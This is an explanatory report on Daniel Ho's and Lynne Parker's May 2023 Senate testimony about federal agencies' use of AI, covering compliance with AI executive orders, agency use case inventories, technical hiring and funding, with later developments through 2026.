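# Daniel Ho and Lynne Parker at the May 2023 Senate hearing on artificial intelligence in government

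## The hearing, the two witnesses and the rules they discussed

On 16 May 2023 the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing titled "Artificial Intelligence in Government", about how federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) and how they should govern that use. Two of the five witnesses were professors with long experience of the subject. Daniel Ho of Stanford University studies how agencies work, and his research team had measured how far they complied with existing rules on AI. Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee had led AI policy in the White House until August 2022. Ho made four recommendations and Parker made ten. Several of these concerned duties that a president or Congress had already imposed but agencies had not yet carried out.

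### The hearing

Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, chaired the committee. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The two have since exchanged roles. Peters had begun a series of hearings on AI that spring. The first, the committee's *Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities* (2023), took place on 8 March and covered the technology in general. The second, in May, covered the government's own use of AI. A third followed on 14 September, according to the committee's transcript (2023). The official record of the May hearing is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), S. Hrg. 118-686.

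Peters explained the choice of subject in his opening remarks, *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (2023). He said agencies were already using AI to deliver services, assess security threats and automate routine work, and gave two examples of what could go wrong. A recent study had found that an algorithm at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, wrongly recommended Black taxpayers for audit more often than white ones. At least a dozen states had used algorithms to decide who qualified for disability benefits, and thousands of people lost help that let them live independently, with little chance to learn why or to appeal.

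On the same day, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a better-known AI hearing with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) gives that hearing's full title as "Oversight of AI: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Altman's hearing was mainly about rules for the companies that build AI, while Peters's was about agencies that buy, build or regulate it.

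Three other people testified beside Ho and Parker:

- Richard Eppink, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, had spent more than a decade on a lawsuit over an automated system that cut the care budgets of people with developmental disabilities. He described the case in *AI in Government* (2023).
- Taka Ariga was chief data scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Ariga's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarised GAO's framework for auditing AI systems and its work on the shortage of digital staff.
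- Jacob Siegel, a writer, agreed with Paul that government should not use AI to censor constitutionally protected speech, according to the Office of Senator Rand Paul's *Dr. Paul Warns of Threat to Freedom of Thought and Expression* (2023).

### Who Ho and Parker were

Ho is a professor of law and political science. In May 2023 he was associate director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and director of its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which works with many federal agencies. Stanford Law School's *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2023) lists him as senior adviser on responsible AI to the Department of Labor and as a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the White House.

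Ho's written testimony, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2023), drew mainly on two pieces of his own research. In a 2020 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies make decisions, he and three other scholars found early uses of AI in nearly half of the 142 largest federal agencies. In a 2022 study, he, Christie Lawrence and Isaac Cui examined whether agencies had done what the existing AI laws and orders required.

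Parker is a computer scientist who has worked on AI and robotics for more than thirty years. She had been a division director at the National Science Foundation and interim dean of engineering at the University of Tennessee. She then served for four years in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Presidents Trump and Biden (*Testimony of Lynne E. Parker*, 2023). Her posts there included assistant director for AI, deputy chief technology officer of the United States and founding director of the National AI Initiative Office. By the time of the hearing, she was back at the university in Knoxville, running its AI initiative for the state.

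Parker's former post had been vacant for nine months when Senator Maggie Hassan asked her about it. Parker answered that the "leadership vacuum" had made it harder to carry out good policies already in place. Manchester Ink Link published the exchange in *D.C. Homeland Security committee Q&A with Sen. Hassan*.

Both witnesses testified in a personal capacity, but their positions still affect how to read their testimony. Parker knew from experience why White House instructions arrive late or fail to take hold, but she was also judging a system she had helped run. Ho pointed out that his proposal for a senior AI official in each agency came from the first-year report of the advisory committee on which he sat, so that report does not count as independent support for it.

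Parker returned to government in January 2025 for about seven months. Trump chose her as executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and as counselor to the director of OSTP, according to the American Institute of Physics. She also became OSTP's principal deputy director, its second-highest post. In August, shortly after the administration published its AI plan, she announced that she was leaving. FedScoop's *Dean Ball* reported her exit on 12 August 2025. MeriTalk's *Lynne Parker Departs White House OSTP* quotes a farewell post in which Parker wrote that she had come back with one goal, to help the office get off to a fast start, and was going back to retirement.

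Ho stayed at Stanford. Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho* lists his seat on California's Gubernatorial Innovation Council as current public service, and his terms at the Labor Department and on the national advisory committee as past service. According to Stanford HAI's *Daniel E. Ho*, the *New York Times* reported in July 2026 that New York State was overhauling outdated regulations with AI tools he had developed.

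### The offices responsible

Responsibility for AI in the federal government lies with several offices, and their powers differ a good deal.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that manages federal agencies. It oversees their performance, purchasing, finances and information technology, and it issues memoranda that they must follow. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. It has expertise and can bring people together, but it does not manage agencies. Congress created the National AI Initiative Office, which is part of OSTP, to coordinate federal work on AI research, education and workforce training.

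The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the rules for federal hiring and defines each occupational series, the official job category under which agencies advertise, grade and count posts. Without a series for AI, an agency that wants a machine learning specialist has to advertise the post under another series, and nobody can easily count how many of these specialists the government employs.

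A fifth body, the General Services Administration, provides shared services to other agencies and houses an AI Center of Excellence that helps them adopt AI. Parker pointed out that neither this center nor her former office had the job of leading agencies in their day-to-day use and governance of AI.

### Two executive orders and a statute

The rules Ho's team had checked came from two executive orders and one act of Congress. Presidents issue executive orders to direct the agencies. A later president can withdraw an executive order, but an act of Congress stays in force until it expires or Congress changes it.

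President Trump signed the first of the three, Executive Order 13859 (the "AI Leadership Order"), in February 2019. It told agencies to prioritize AI research, give researchers more access to federal data and computing power, and support training. It also dealt with how agencies regulate AI in the private sector. OMB had 180 days to write a memorandum on how to approach such regulation. Each agency with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to review those powers and send OMB a plan. Ho called these AI Plans, and this report calls them Agency AI Plans. A health regulator, for example, would list the laws that let it control AI in medical devices and say what rules it intended to make. OMB did not issue its memorandum, M-21-06, until November 2020, more than a year late, so the plans were due in May 2021.

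In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, the Trustworthy AI Order, which concerns the AI that agencies use themselves. It set nine principles. An agency's AI should be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values;
- purposeful and performance-driven;
- accurate, reliable and effective;
- safe, secure and resilient;
- understandable;
- responsible and traceable;
- regularly monitored;
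- transparent;
- accountable.

Principles this broad are hard to check from outside. The order's most concrete requirement was that every agency prepare an AI use case inventory, a yearly list of its uses of AI, and share it with other agencies and, as far as law and practicality allowed, with the public. The Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the agencies' heads of information technology, had 60 days to write the instructions. Agencies then had 180 days to complete their first inventories. Each agency also had to name an official responsible for carrying out the order, and OMB had 180 days to publish a roadmap for further guidance. The order excluded AI in defense and national security systems, as well as AI research and development, so even a complete set of inventories would not cover all of the government's work with AI.

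Congress passed the AI in Government Act in the same month, as part of a large government funding law. The act gave the General Services Administration's AI center a basis in statute and set deadlines for two other offices. OMB had 270 days, until September 2021, to send every agency guidance on buying and using AI, including how to find and reduce discriminatory effects. Each agency then had 180 days to publish a plan for following the guidance, or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OPM had until July 2022 to create or update an occupational series for AI and to estimate how many AI workers each agency had and would need.

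On the day of the hearing, OMB's guidance and OPM's forecast were both overdue. OMB had announced on 4 May that it would publish draft guidance for comment that summer.

### What they agreed on, and where they began

Ho and Parker both wanted agencies to use AI and thought that government should set an example by using it responsibly. Parker hoped that private companies would copy agencies that improved their services while protecting privacy and civil rights. She listed uses that few people would object to, such as predicting hurricane paths, mapping forests and scheduling maintenance, and argued that they do not need the same oversight as uses that affect people's rights or benefits. She wanted every agency to start by assessing the risks of each use under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in January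 2023. Agencies could do this without waiting for OMB.

Ho argued for adoption using the example of the Social Security Administration, whose judges can hear more than half a million disability appeals a year. In a pilot, the agency used AI to group similar cases so that a staff member could work through many of one kind and learn that area of law well. The agency reported that processing time fell by 12 percent and that judges sent 7.5 percent fewer cases back to the attorneys who worked on them. It later built a tool that lets judges check a draft decision for about 30 kinds of error. The pilot figures are the agency's own, and it had been investing in its data since the 1990s, so most agencies could not expect the same result quickly.

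The two witnesses started from different problems. Ho's was that agencies had not followed existing rules. Most had never filed an Agency AI Plan, and their inventories were inconsistent. He attributed this to gaps in leadership, planning and capacity, and above all to a lack of people with technical skills. The same lack, in his view, weakens regulation. The Food and Drug Administration's approvals of AI medical devices appear to rest on data from a limited number of hospitals, and regulators need staff who know to check for this because an algorithm that works well in one hospital can do much worse in another.

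Parker began by saying that OMB had never given agencies overarching guidance on AI, which was slowing responsible adoption, and that no single body existed to help agencies apply such guidance once it came. She also took a more favorable view of the inventories, treating it as growing transparency that twenty departments and agencies had catalogued their uses of AI by 10 May 2023.

Ho and Parker differ in emphasis, since Ho also asked for stronger leadership and Parker also asked for more skilled staff, but the difference affects what to fix first. A good memorandum from OMB should help a great deal if agencies fail because nobody has told them what to do, but it may only add to their unmet requirements if they lack the people to do it. The dates of the three instruments give each witness some support. Agencies were still waiting for the guidance on their own use of AI that Congress had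 ordered OMB to issue by September 2021. However, they had had OMB's instructions for the Agency AI Plans since November 2020, and most still did not file one.

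## How far agencies had complied with the AI orders

Ho wrote the study behind his testimony with Lawrence and Cui. Stanford HAI first published it in December 2022 as a white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy*. The three presented a later version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho 2023), at a conference in Montréal in August 2023. Its appendices give enough detail to check the totals in the main text, and some of those totals are wrong.

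### How the team checked

The team read the AI Leadership Order, the Trustworthy AI Order and the AI in Government Act line by line and listed every action that a federal body "shall" take. They found 46 requirements and set aside one whose deadline had not yet passed, leaving 45.

They sorted these into three types. Twenty-six were time-boxed, meaning a body had to do something by a set date, such as write a report within 90 days. Four were open-ended, requiring a product but setting no date. The other 15 were ongoing duties, such as treating AI as a research priority when drawing up a budget, and often didn't specify a product.

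In October and November 2022 the team searched public sources for evidence on each requirement and sorted the requirements into three categories. "Implemented" meant that the responsible body had met the requirement, even if late, or that public information strongly suggested it was doing so. "Not implemented" meant that a deadline had passed with no public sign of the result, or that the evidence strongly suggested inaction. "Not known" meant that nobody had reported clearly on the requirement, often because the law did not require a public report.

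The last two marks can be hard to tell apart. If a deadline passes and no document is published, the agency may have done nothing, or it may have sent a document to another office without publishing it. The team resolved doubts in the agencies' favor and marked 12 of the 26 requirements with deadlines as not known, so agencies may have missed some of those 12 deadlines.

The team searched separately for each agency's AI Plan and AI use case inventory, the two requirements that applied to many agencies. They tried the web address specified in the official instructions, a general web search, the agency's own search engine, and AI.gov, the government's AI website. An ordinary citizen might take the same steps, and the team argued that a document meant for the public should be easy to find.

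### What the totals show

The appendix tables give these results:

| Law | Requirements | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

The main text of the conference version gives the number of requirements implemented as 11 of 45, "roughly 27 percent", but 11 of 45 is 24 percent. The correct number is 12. The summary table also appears to have two column headings swapped, so that the results for "implemented" are under "not implemented". Agencies had carried out one in six of the AI in Government Act's requirements and missed all four of its deadlines, but the table as printed shows 67 percent of the requirements as implemented.

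The best-known finding, in both versions, is that the team could verify fewer than 40 percent of the requirements as implemented. This is true, but the actual figure was well below that, at 27 percent. Neither version explains the choice of 40 percent. The number may come from the AI Leadership Order, which had the highest rate of the three laws at 39 percent.

For more than 60 percent of the requirements, the team could not verify that agencies had complied. This included the 16 percent where it found clear failure. For the rest of these, it could not tell whether agencies had complied.

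All seven of the requirements that agencies clearly failed to meet had deadlines. When an agency ignores a duty to "consider" something, there is no missing document for a researcher to find, so this pattern does not show that deadlines made agencies less likely to act. A requirement could also count as implemented even if it was met late, as with a report to the president on cloud computing for AI research that came about 16 months after its deadline.

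### Agency AI Plans

The AI Leadership Order required plans from agencies that had regulatory powers and worked with AI in certain ways. It left the leaders of an interagency committee to decide which agencies these were, but the committee did not publish a list. The team asked a committee member and got no answer, so it drew up its own list of 41: the 15 departments, six other senior agencies and offices, 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

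Five of the 41 agencies had posted a plan by November 2022, 18 months after the due date, and the other 36 (88 percent) had not. Ho's written testimony says these 36 agencies "failed to submit" plans, which goes slightly further than the evidence. The team had looked for published plans, and an agency could have emailed its plan to OMB without posting it. OMB had told agencies to do both, so such an agency would still have broken the rules.

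The choice of 41 agencies is also debatable, because it includes OMB and OSTP, which mainly deal with other parts of government rather than private companies. But a stricter list would give a similar result. Among the 15 departments, only Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs had posted plans, so 80 percent had not. The Department of Transportation had not posted one, although it contains the agencies that regulate civil aviation and vehicle safety.

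The five published plans varied greatly. OMB's template had sections on an agency's legal powers over AI, the information it collected from companies, the most important uses of AI in its field, barriers to those uses and planned regulations. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes, 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 barriers and four planned regulatory actions. The barriers included data held separately by different organizations and concerns about health privacy law.

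Lawrence and colleagues think the health department did well because it already had an AI strategy and a guide to trustworthy AI, and the Food and Drug Administration had a plan for regulating AI in medical devices. The Department of Energy's answer of "None" could be correct, since it may have few powers over private uses of AI, but the public cannot tell from that answer whether the department checked.

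Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and USAID also reported no legal powers to regulate AI, though the first two listed uses that interested them. Only one of the 41 agencies had therefore published a plan identifying any such power, although identifying them was a main purpose of the exercise.

### AI use case inventories

The duty to publish an inventory covered many more agencies. The team started with a directory of 278 agencies and sub-agencies and removed defense and intelligence bodies, independent regulators and a few that no longer existed. Of the remaining 220, 168 (76 percent) had no inventory of their own and no entry in their parent agency's inventory.

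That figure probably overstates the problem. Some of the 168 may have had no AI to report, and the instructions did not make clear whether such agencies had to say so. The Department of Justice's inventory, for example, included uses from two of its 14 sub-agencies, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Drug Enforcement Administration. The team counted the other 12 as not having complied, although some may not have used AI.

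To deal with this, the team repeated the count for agencies with more than 400 employees, and then for agencies where Ho and other scholars had found AI in use or under consideration in 2019. They also did each count twice, once treating sub-agencies as separate and once combining them with their parent agencies.

| Agencies | Without an inventory, sub-agencies separate | Without an inventory, parent agencies only |
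|---|---|---|
| All | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Known AI use | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The last row is the fairest test of compliance, because these agencies probably had something to report. Here too the text and the tables disagree. According to the text, only 11 of the 23 parent agencies had published an inventory, but the table gives 11 as the number that had not. The appendix lists the 23 agencies and supports the table, showing that 12 had published one.

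The 11 agencies without an inventory included the Treasury, the Department of Education, the Postal Service and the Department of Housing and Urban Development. The housing department had posted a statement that it had no relevant uses, which the team did not accept because the earlier research had found at least one. The team was less sure that two others, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission, had any current use to report. Without those two, nine of 21 agencies, or 43 percent, lacked an inventory.

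### What the inventories left out

Even agencies that published inventories often left out some uses of AI. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, uses a facial recognition system called the Traveler Verification Service to match the faces of people entering and leaving the country. The agency had been open about the system, publishing six privacy assessments and building a public website about its use of biometrics. But the department's inventory omitted the system, though it listed other uses of AI by the agency.

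By contrast, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which forecasts the weather, listed 36 uses connected with scientific research, out of 49 uses in the Department of Commerce's inventory. A reader comparing the two inventories might conclude that the government used AI mainly for science and hardly at all for checking people's identity.

The Department of Energy listed 45 uses of AI, all from three of its offices. Its fossil fuel office listed none, though it had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. The order's exemption for research and development may have covered some of these projects, but the line between research and ordinary use was unclear, and agencies drew it in different places. The order also exempted AI in common commercial products, which could leave out important uses of a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

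The entries varied in usefulness. US Citizenship and Immigration Services described a model for checking fingerprints before submission. It estimated that the model could catch 98 percent of rejected submissions and might have prevented 42,763 extra appointments in 2020, but would require retaking prints in 11 percent of encounters. The FBI's entry for a system that identifies and prioritizes tips mentioned testing and monitoring but gave no performance measures.

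### Why Ho and Parker gave different accounts

In May 2023, Parker counted 20 departments and agencies with inventories. Her account was more favorable than Ho's complaint that the inventories were inconsistent, but both can be true. The Stanford team had found 17 parent agencies with inventories in November 2022, so 20 six months later is not surprising.

Parker counted the agencies that had complied but did not compare them with the number that should have. Twenty agencies would be about a quarter of the 78 parent agencies on the Stanford list. The rate was much higher among major agencies. The Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 gives OMB extra authority over the finances of 24 major agencies, 22 of which had to publish inventories. By November 2022, 17 of the 22 (77 percent) had posted either an inventory or a statement that they had no relevant uses. Ho was also concerned with what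 the inventories contained, which a count of agencies does not measure.

Lawrence and colleagues name eight agencies that posted an inventory or an explanation after the white paper came out, including the Treasury, the Department of Education and the General Services Administration. The appendix lists two of the eight, the Departments of the Interior and Transportation, as already having inventories in 2022, so some of the postings may have been updates. All but one of the late publishers the team knew of were subject to the 1990 act. They took this as a sign that the White House can get agencies to comply when it pays attention.

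### How far the evidence goes

The study's greatest limitation is that the team could see only public information. The team replies that so many missed deadlines are worrying in any case, and that the difficulty of finding evidence is revealing. This answer is convincing for plans and inventories, which agencies had to publish, but less so for the 26 requirements marked as not known, many of which did not call for a public report.

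Adding up the requirements also gives them all equal weight. One required the Chief Information Officers Council to publish a list of interagency groups that agencies could join, and another required OMB to guide the whole government's use of AI. The authors accept this criticism and published their results line by line so that others could weight them differently. They also point out that several of the most important requirements were unmet. The scoring also gave little credit for partial success. The requirement to publish Agency AI Plans counts as a single failure, although five agencies had published one.

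The team also did not compare AI rules with rules on other subjects. Agencies miss many kinds of deadlines, and the team concedes that the agencies' record on AI may be no worse than usual. It found few similar studies for comparison, apart from a Government Accountability Office review of a 2018 law on open data. The study is good evidence that agencies followed these three laws poorly, but it cannot show that AI was the reason.

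Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame the agencies' failures on a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. This is an inference, because they did not measure staffing or budgets at the agencies. They also suggest that agencies may have taken the Trustworthy AI Order less seriously because Trump signed it in the last weeks of his first term, and that some may disclose more when it helps them win funding. The funding motive could explain the weather agency's long list.

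The late inventories raise some doubt about the staffing explanation. Several large agencies published theirs within seven months of the white paper, which suggests that they had lacked pressure or clear instructions more than technical staff. But some may have been working on their inventories already, and publishing a list takes far less expertise than making sure it is complete.

### The inventories from 2023 to 2026

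In 2022 Congress wrote the inventory requirement into that year's defense authorization act, so it no longer depends on an executive order. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 21 agencies reported their AI uses in 2023 and 41 in 2025. The 2025 inventories listed more than 3,600 uses, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023.

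The rise in the number of reporting agencies improves on the situation Ho described. Thirteen agencies with at least 15,000 employees reported in both 2023 and 2025, so the growth came from smaller ones. No agency with fewer than 1,000 employees reported in 2023, but 11 did in 2025. However, calculating a compliance rate from the figure of 41 requires knowing how many agencies should have reported.

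The rise in the number of uses is harder to interpret. Brookings attributes it partly to wider use of AI and partly to clearer instructions from OMB about what to report. Agencies still compile their own entries, and some offices are unsure what to include or how much detail to give. Many entries have no permanent identifying number, so it is difficult to follow a system from year to year. The inventories also leave out AI projects run through the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration launched in 2025 to cut waste and fraud.

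A longer inventory is not necessarily more complete, since an agency could add a hundred routine office tools and still leave out a system that affects people's rights. The Stanford team noticed the missing facial recognition system only because Customs and Border Protection had described it elsewhere. Outsiders have no such check for a system an agency has never mentioned publicly.

The entries for riskier systems allow a more direct test of compliance. In 2025 agencies classed 445 uses, about 12 percent of the total, as "high-impact". They had to give information about safeguards for each one, such as testing before use, monitoring and ways to appeal. More than 85 percent of the entries for high-impact systems already in use lacked at least some of the required information. Some of these systems may have the safeguards, but the public cannot confirm it from the inventory.

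The number of high-impact systems also depends on a definition that has changed. In 2024 the extra requirements applied to AI that could "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, but in 2025 they applied only where AI was the "principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Some of these help FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first. Agencies no longer have to report the extra safeguards for a system once it loses the label, so the record can look more complete even if the system has not changed.

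## Skilled people, computing and data in government

Ho attributed much of the agencies' poor record of carrying out the AI orders to a lack of people who understand the technology. Parker also said agencies were short of workers who could design, buy and manage AI systems. They proposed ways to recruit such people and asked Congress to pay for the data and computing that AI work requires.

### Why Ho put technical staff first

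In his written testimony, Ho said the biggest obstacle to both agencies' own use of AI and effective regulation of it was the difficulty of getting technical talent into government. "Government cannot govern AI if it does not understand AI," he wrote. Agencies need staff who can tell whether the AI systems they buy or build work, and regulators need staff who know how such systems fail. Where these people are scarce, new rules will achieve little until agencies hire more of them.

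Ho's main statistic came from the AI Index, a yearly report by the Stanford institute where he was associate director. It showed that 65 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry, 28 percent into academia and less than 2 percent into government. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Witnesses Call For AI Transparency* (2023) gave the last figure as the share of all AI personnel who work in government, which is a different and unsupported claim. Even the correct figure is limited evidence of a shortage, because many jobs on an agency's AI team do not require a doctorate and the figure does not measure how many posts agencies were offering.

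Ho's evidence on regulation was that the Food and Drug Administration appeared to approve AI medical devices based on data from few hospitals, a finding he and five colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. The study documents a weakness in the approvals but does not show that a lack of staff caused it. The agency may have understood the problem but accepted the evidence companies could supply.

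Ho also described a Stanford doctoral student in AI who went to work with a federal agency. The agency's software was decades old, and it had too few of the advanced processors needed for AI work. The student gave up on government and returned to industry. This is an anecdote about one person at one unnamed agency, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, shared Ho's concern. He told a House subcommittee in March 2023 that he saw no progress in reforming how government hires and promotes technical people.

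Events since the hearing support Ho more on oversight than on adoption. The number of AI uses in agencies' inventories grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, although agencies advertised few AI jobs. Contractors did much of the work. Agencies reported who developed the system for more than 1,600 of the uses they listed in 2025, and Brookings found that contractors helped develop about 63 percent of them. Among systems in full use, the share was 72 percent. An agency can therefore adopt AI with few specialists of its own, but it still needs someone who can check the contractor's work.

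### What Social Security achieved

Ho's example of success was the Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to about 18 million Americans a year. In a pilot he called "micro-specialization," staff worked through disability appeals that AI had grouped by similarity. The agency reported that processing time fell by 12 percent and judges returned 7.5 percent fewer cases.

These figures do not separate the effect of AI from the effect of specialization. Staff might have gained as much if someone had sorted the cases by hand, although that would be slow for hundreds of thousands of appeals. The example better supports Ho's point about preparation, because the agency had spent years collecting usable data before it ran the pilot or built its tool for checking draft decisions. It also had an official committed to the work, whom some called the "Steve Jobs of the SSA".

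Senator Hassan asked Ho whether AI might automate government jobs. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, Ho replied that agencies should use it to augment federal staff rather than replace them, because a human has to be in charge of these systems. Senator Alex Padilla agreed. As California's secretary of state, he had introduced the state government's first chatbot, and he said it had freed resources for more important work without causing layoffs.

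### A job category for AI

Parker wanted OPM to finish the occupational series that Congress had ordered in 2020. Parker pointed out that few universities offered degrees in AI, so agencies could not rely on an applicant's degree to identify the right skills. A series would give agencies a common description of the work.

OPM first identified the skills needed for AI work, publishing a list of 43 general and 14 technical competencies in July 2023. But in December GAO reported that OPM had still not created or updated an occupational series, and Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) reported in February that this work remained overdue. Ho praised OPM for letting agencies fill AI posts through a faster procedure called direct hire. However, according to Stanford Law School, he warned that without a series and a forecast of staffing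 needs, the White House's "talent surge" could become a "talent blip".

OPM decided against a separate series for AI jobs because AI work draws on several disciplines and occurs in many occupations, including data science, mathematics and software engineering. In April 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024) told agencies that they could classify AI jobs in existing series and add "AI" in parentheses to the job title.

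Under the guidance, a job involves AI work if it meets four conditions:

- the work fits OPM's definition of AI work;
- the employee does it regularly;
- it takes up at least 25 percent of the employee's time;
- the agency would require advanced AI skills when hiring for the post.

The new title is only for people who spend most of their time on AI. A statistician who spends a third of the week on AI could meet the four conditions but not qualify for the title. Counting AI staff by job title would miss that person, so the new title only partly solves the problem of counting AI staff.

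GAO concluded in May 2024 that OPM had produced the required estimate and forecast of AI workers but had neither created nor updated a series. OPM later said in its *Appendix* on audit recommendations for the 2026 budget year that it had completed its corrective actions and was reporting them to GAO. The law allowed OPM to update an existing series instead of creating one, so whether OPM complied depends partly on whether a new title counts as an update.

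A separate AI series now looks unlikely. In *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard* (2026), OPM director Scott Kupor announced new rules for series 2210, the general category for information technology jobs. He named AI as one of several technologies changing this work and argued that job standards had to adapt faster because technical skills go out of date quickly. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Elevates Tech Over Reading Skills For New Hires*, this was the first step in a plan to update more than 600 job classifications and cut their number by at least a quarter. Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) reported the start of the wider review on 30 November.

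Parker also proposed a national framework of AI skills, modeled on one for cybersecurity first published in 2017. The cybersecurity framework, developed under the lead of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the tasks in each kind of job and the knowledge and skills they require. Students can use it to decide what to learn, and employers to decide what to look for. OPM's competencies serve some of the same purposes for federal jobs, and in 2024 it added a set for civil engineers, who increasingly use AI in work on infrastructure. Parker's framework would also have covered private employers and colleges.

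### Recruitment before and after the 2025 cuts

Ho asked Congress to create new career paths for technical staff. He suggested building on the US Digital Service, a White House technology team, and on agencies' partnerships with companies or universities. Specialists would get jobs that used their expertise and would work in teams with people who knew the agency's programs. Ho's lab at Stanford has partnerships of this kind, so he had direct experience of them but also a stake in their growth.

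According to MeriTalk, Parker advised bringing in outside experts through the Presidential Innovation Fellows program and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and other public bodies. These experts can start sooner than permanent staff, but they take what they have learned with them when they leave. Brookings argues that agencies also need permanent technologists, who know how the agency works and can continue projects after temporary staff leave.

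President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 started a hiring drive. According to early government data, agencies expected to hire about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned to hire another 500 by September 2025. OPM (2024) described a job fair with more than 1,700 registered attendees and about 1,750 individual conversations with agencies. These figures measure plans and interest, not how many people took jobs. GAO also found that agencies had acted on 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements due by March 2024. That is a better record than Ho's team had found for the earlier orders, although GAO chose only requirements with clear products.

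Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration then cut the federal workforce. Recent recruits were easier to dismiss because new federal employees serve a probationary period, which lasts up to three years in some agencies. The US Digital Service became the US DOGE Service and lost staff, and the government closed 18F, a team that had helped agencies build digital services. Brookings could not determine how many of the newly hired AI specialists left.

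The cuts were also relevant to Hassan's question to Ho. The administration openly linked the use of AI to a smaller workforce through the Department of Government Efficiency. Brookings suggests this may have made employees more reluctant to adopt tools that could relieve them of routine work. Government Executive (2026) reported that Democrats at a House hearing in January 2026 questioned whether agencies had the technical workforce to carry out the administration's AI Action Plan after the firings.

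The administration has since returned to recruiting. Its US Tech Force brings technologists into government for two years. Newhouse (2026) noted in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that Kupor was promoting methods the Biden administration had also used, such as job sites for students and single advertisements covering several agencies. In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruitment at the center of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires be early in their careers, according to Newhouse (2026) in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*.

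### How many AI specialists agencies have

OPM estimated the number of AI workers in each agency, as Congress had required, but did so separately from the 2024 guidance. Brookings measured the AI workforce indirectly, by counting job listings. It found that of more than 56,000 technical listings since 2016, just over 1,600, or slightly less than 3 percent, explicitly mentioned AI.

| Period | Listings that mention AI |
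|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 |
| 2021 | 184 |
| 2024 | 318 |
| January 2025 to about April 2026 | 160 (full-time posts requiring AI expertise) |

The 2024 figure was about 8 percent of that year's technical listings. The last figure is about half the 2024 total even though it covers a longer period, but it may use a narrower definition than the others. None of these numbers measures the size of the workforce, because one listing can lead to several hires or none, and some recent advertisements for jobs promoting AI did not mention AI.

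### Money, data and computing

Parker wanted every agency to have AI innovation funds in its annual budget. Agencies start planning their budgets about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, which makes it hard to pay for a technology that changes within months. Money set aside for innovation would let an agency test a new tool without waiting for the next budget.

The Technology Modernization Fund, created in 2017, does part of this job. It has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, and it put $51 million into AI projects after a 2024 call for proposals. The State Department received $18.2 million of this to use generative AI in diplomacy. But agencies must compete for the money with detailed plans and generally have to repay it, whereas Parker's proposal would have given them funds every year. The fund's authorization also lapsed for two months before Congress renewed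 it.

Both witnesses supported the National AI Research Resource. Ho wanted researchers, students and small businesses to have secure access to government data and computing power that only large companies could otherwise afford. He argued that government data is more reliable and representative than text gathered from the web. He cited the Landsat satellite images as an example of the value of shared data. The government made the images free in 2008, and he said they had produced benefits worth $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Parker expected the resource to draw a wider range of people into AI research, some of whom would then choose to work for the government.

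The Landsat example shows the value of free data but not of shared computing. Parker's expectation also depends on graduates choosing government, which few had done. A resource for outside researchers would not have helped Ho's doctoral student, who left because of the agency's own computers. The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the resource in January 2024, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lasting organization to run it.

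### What explains the shortage

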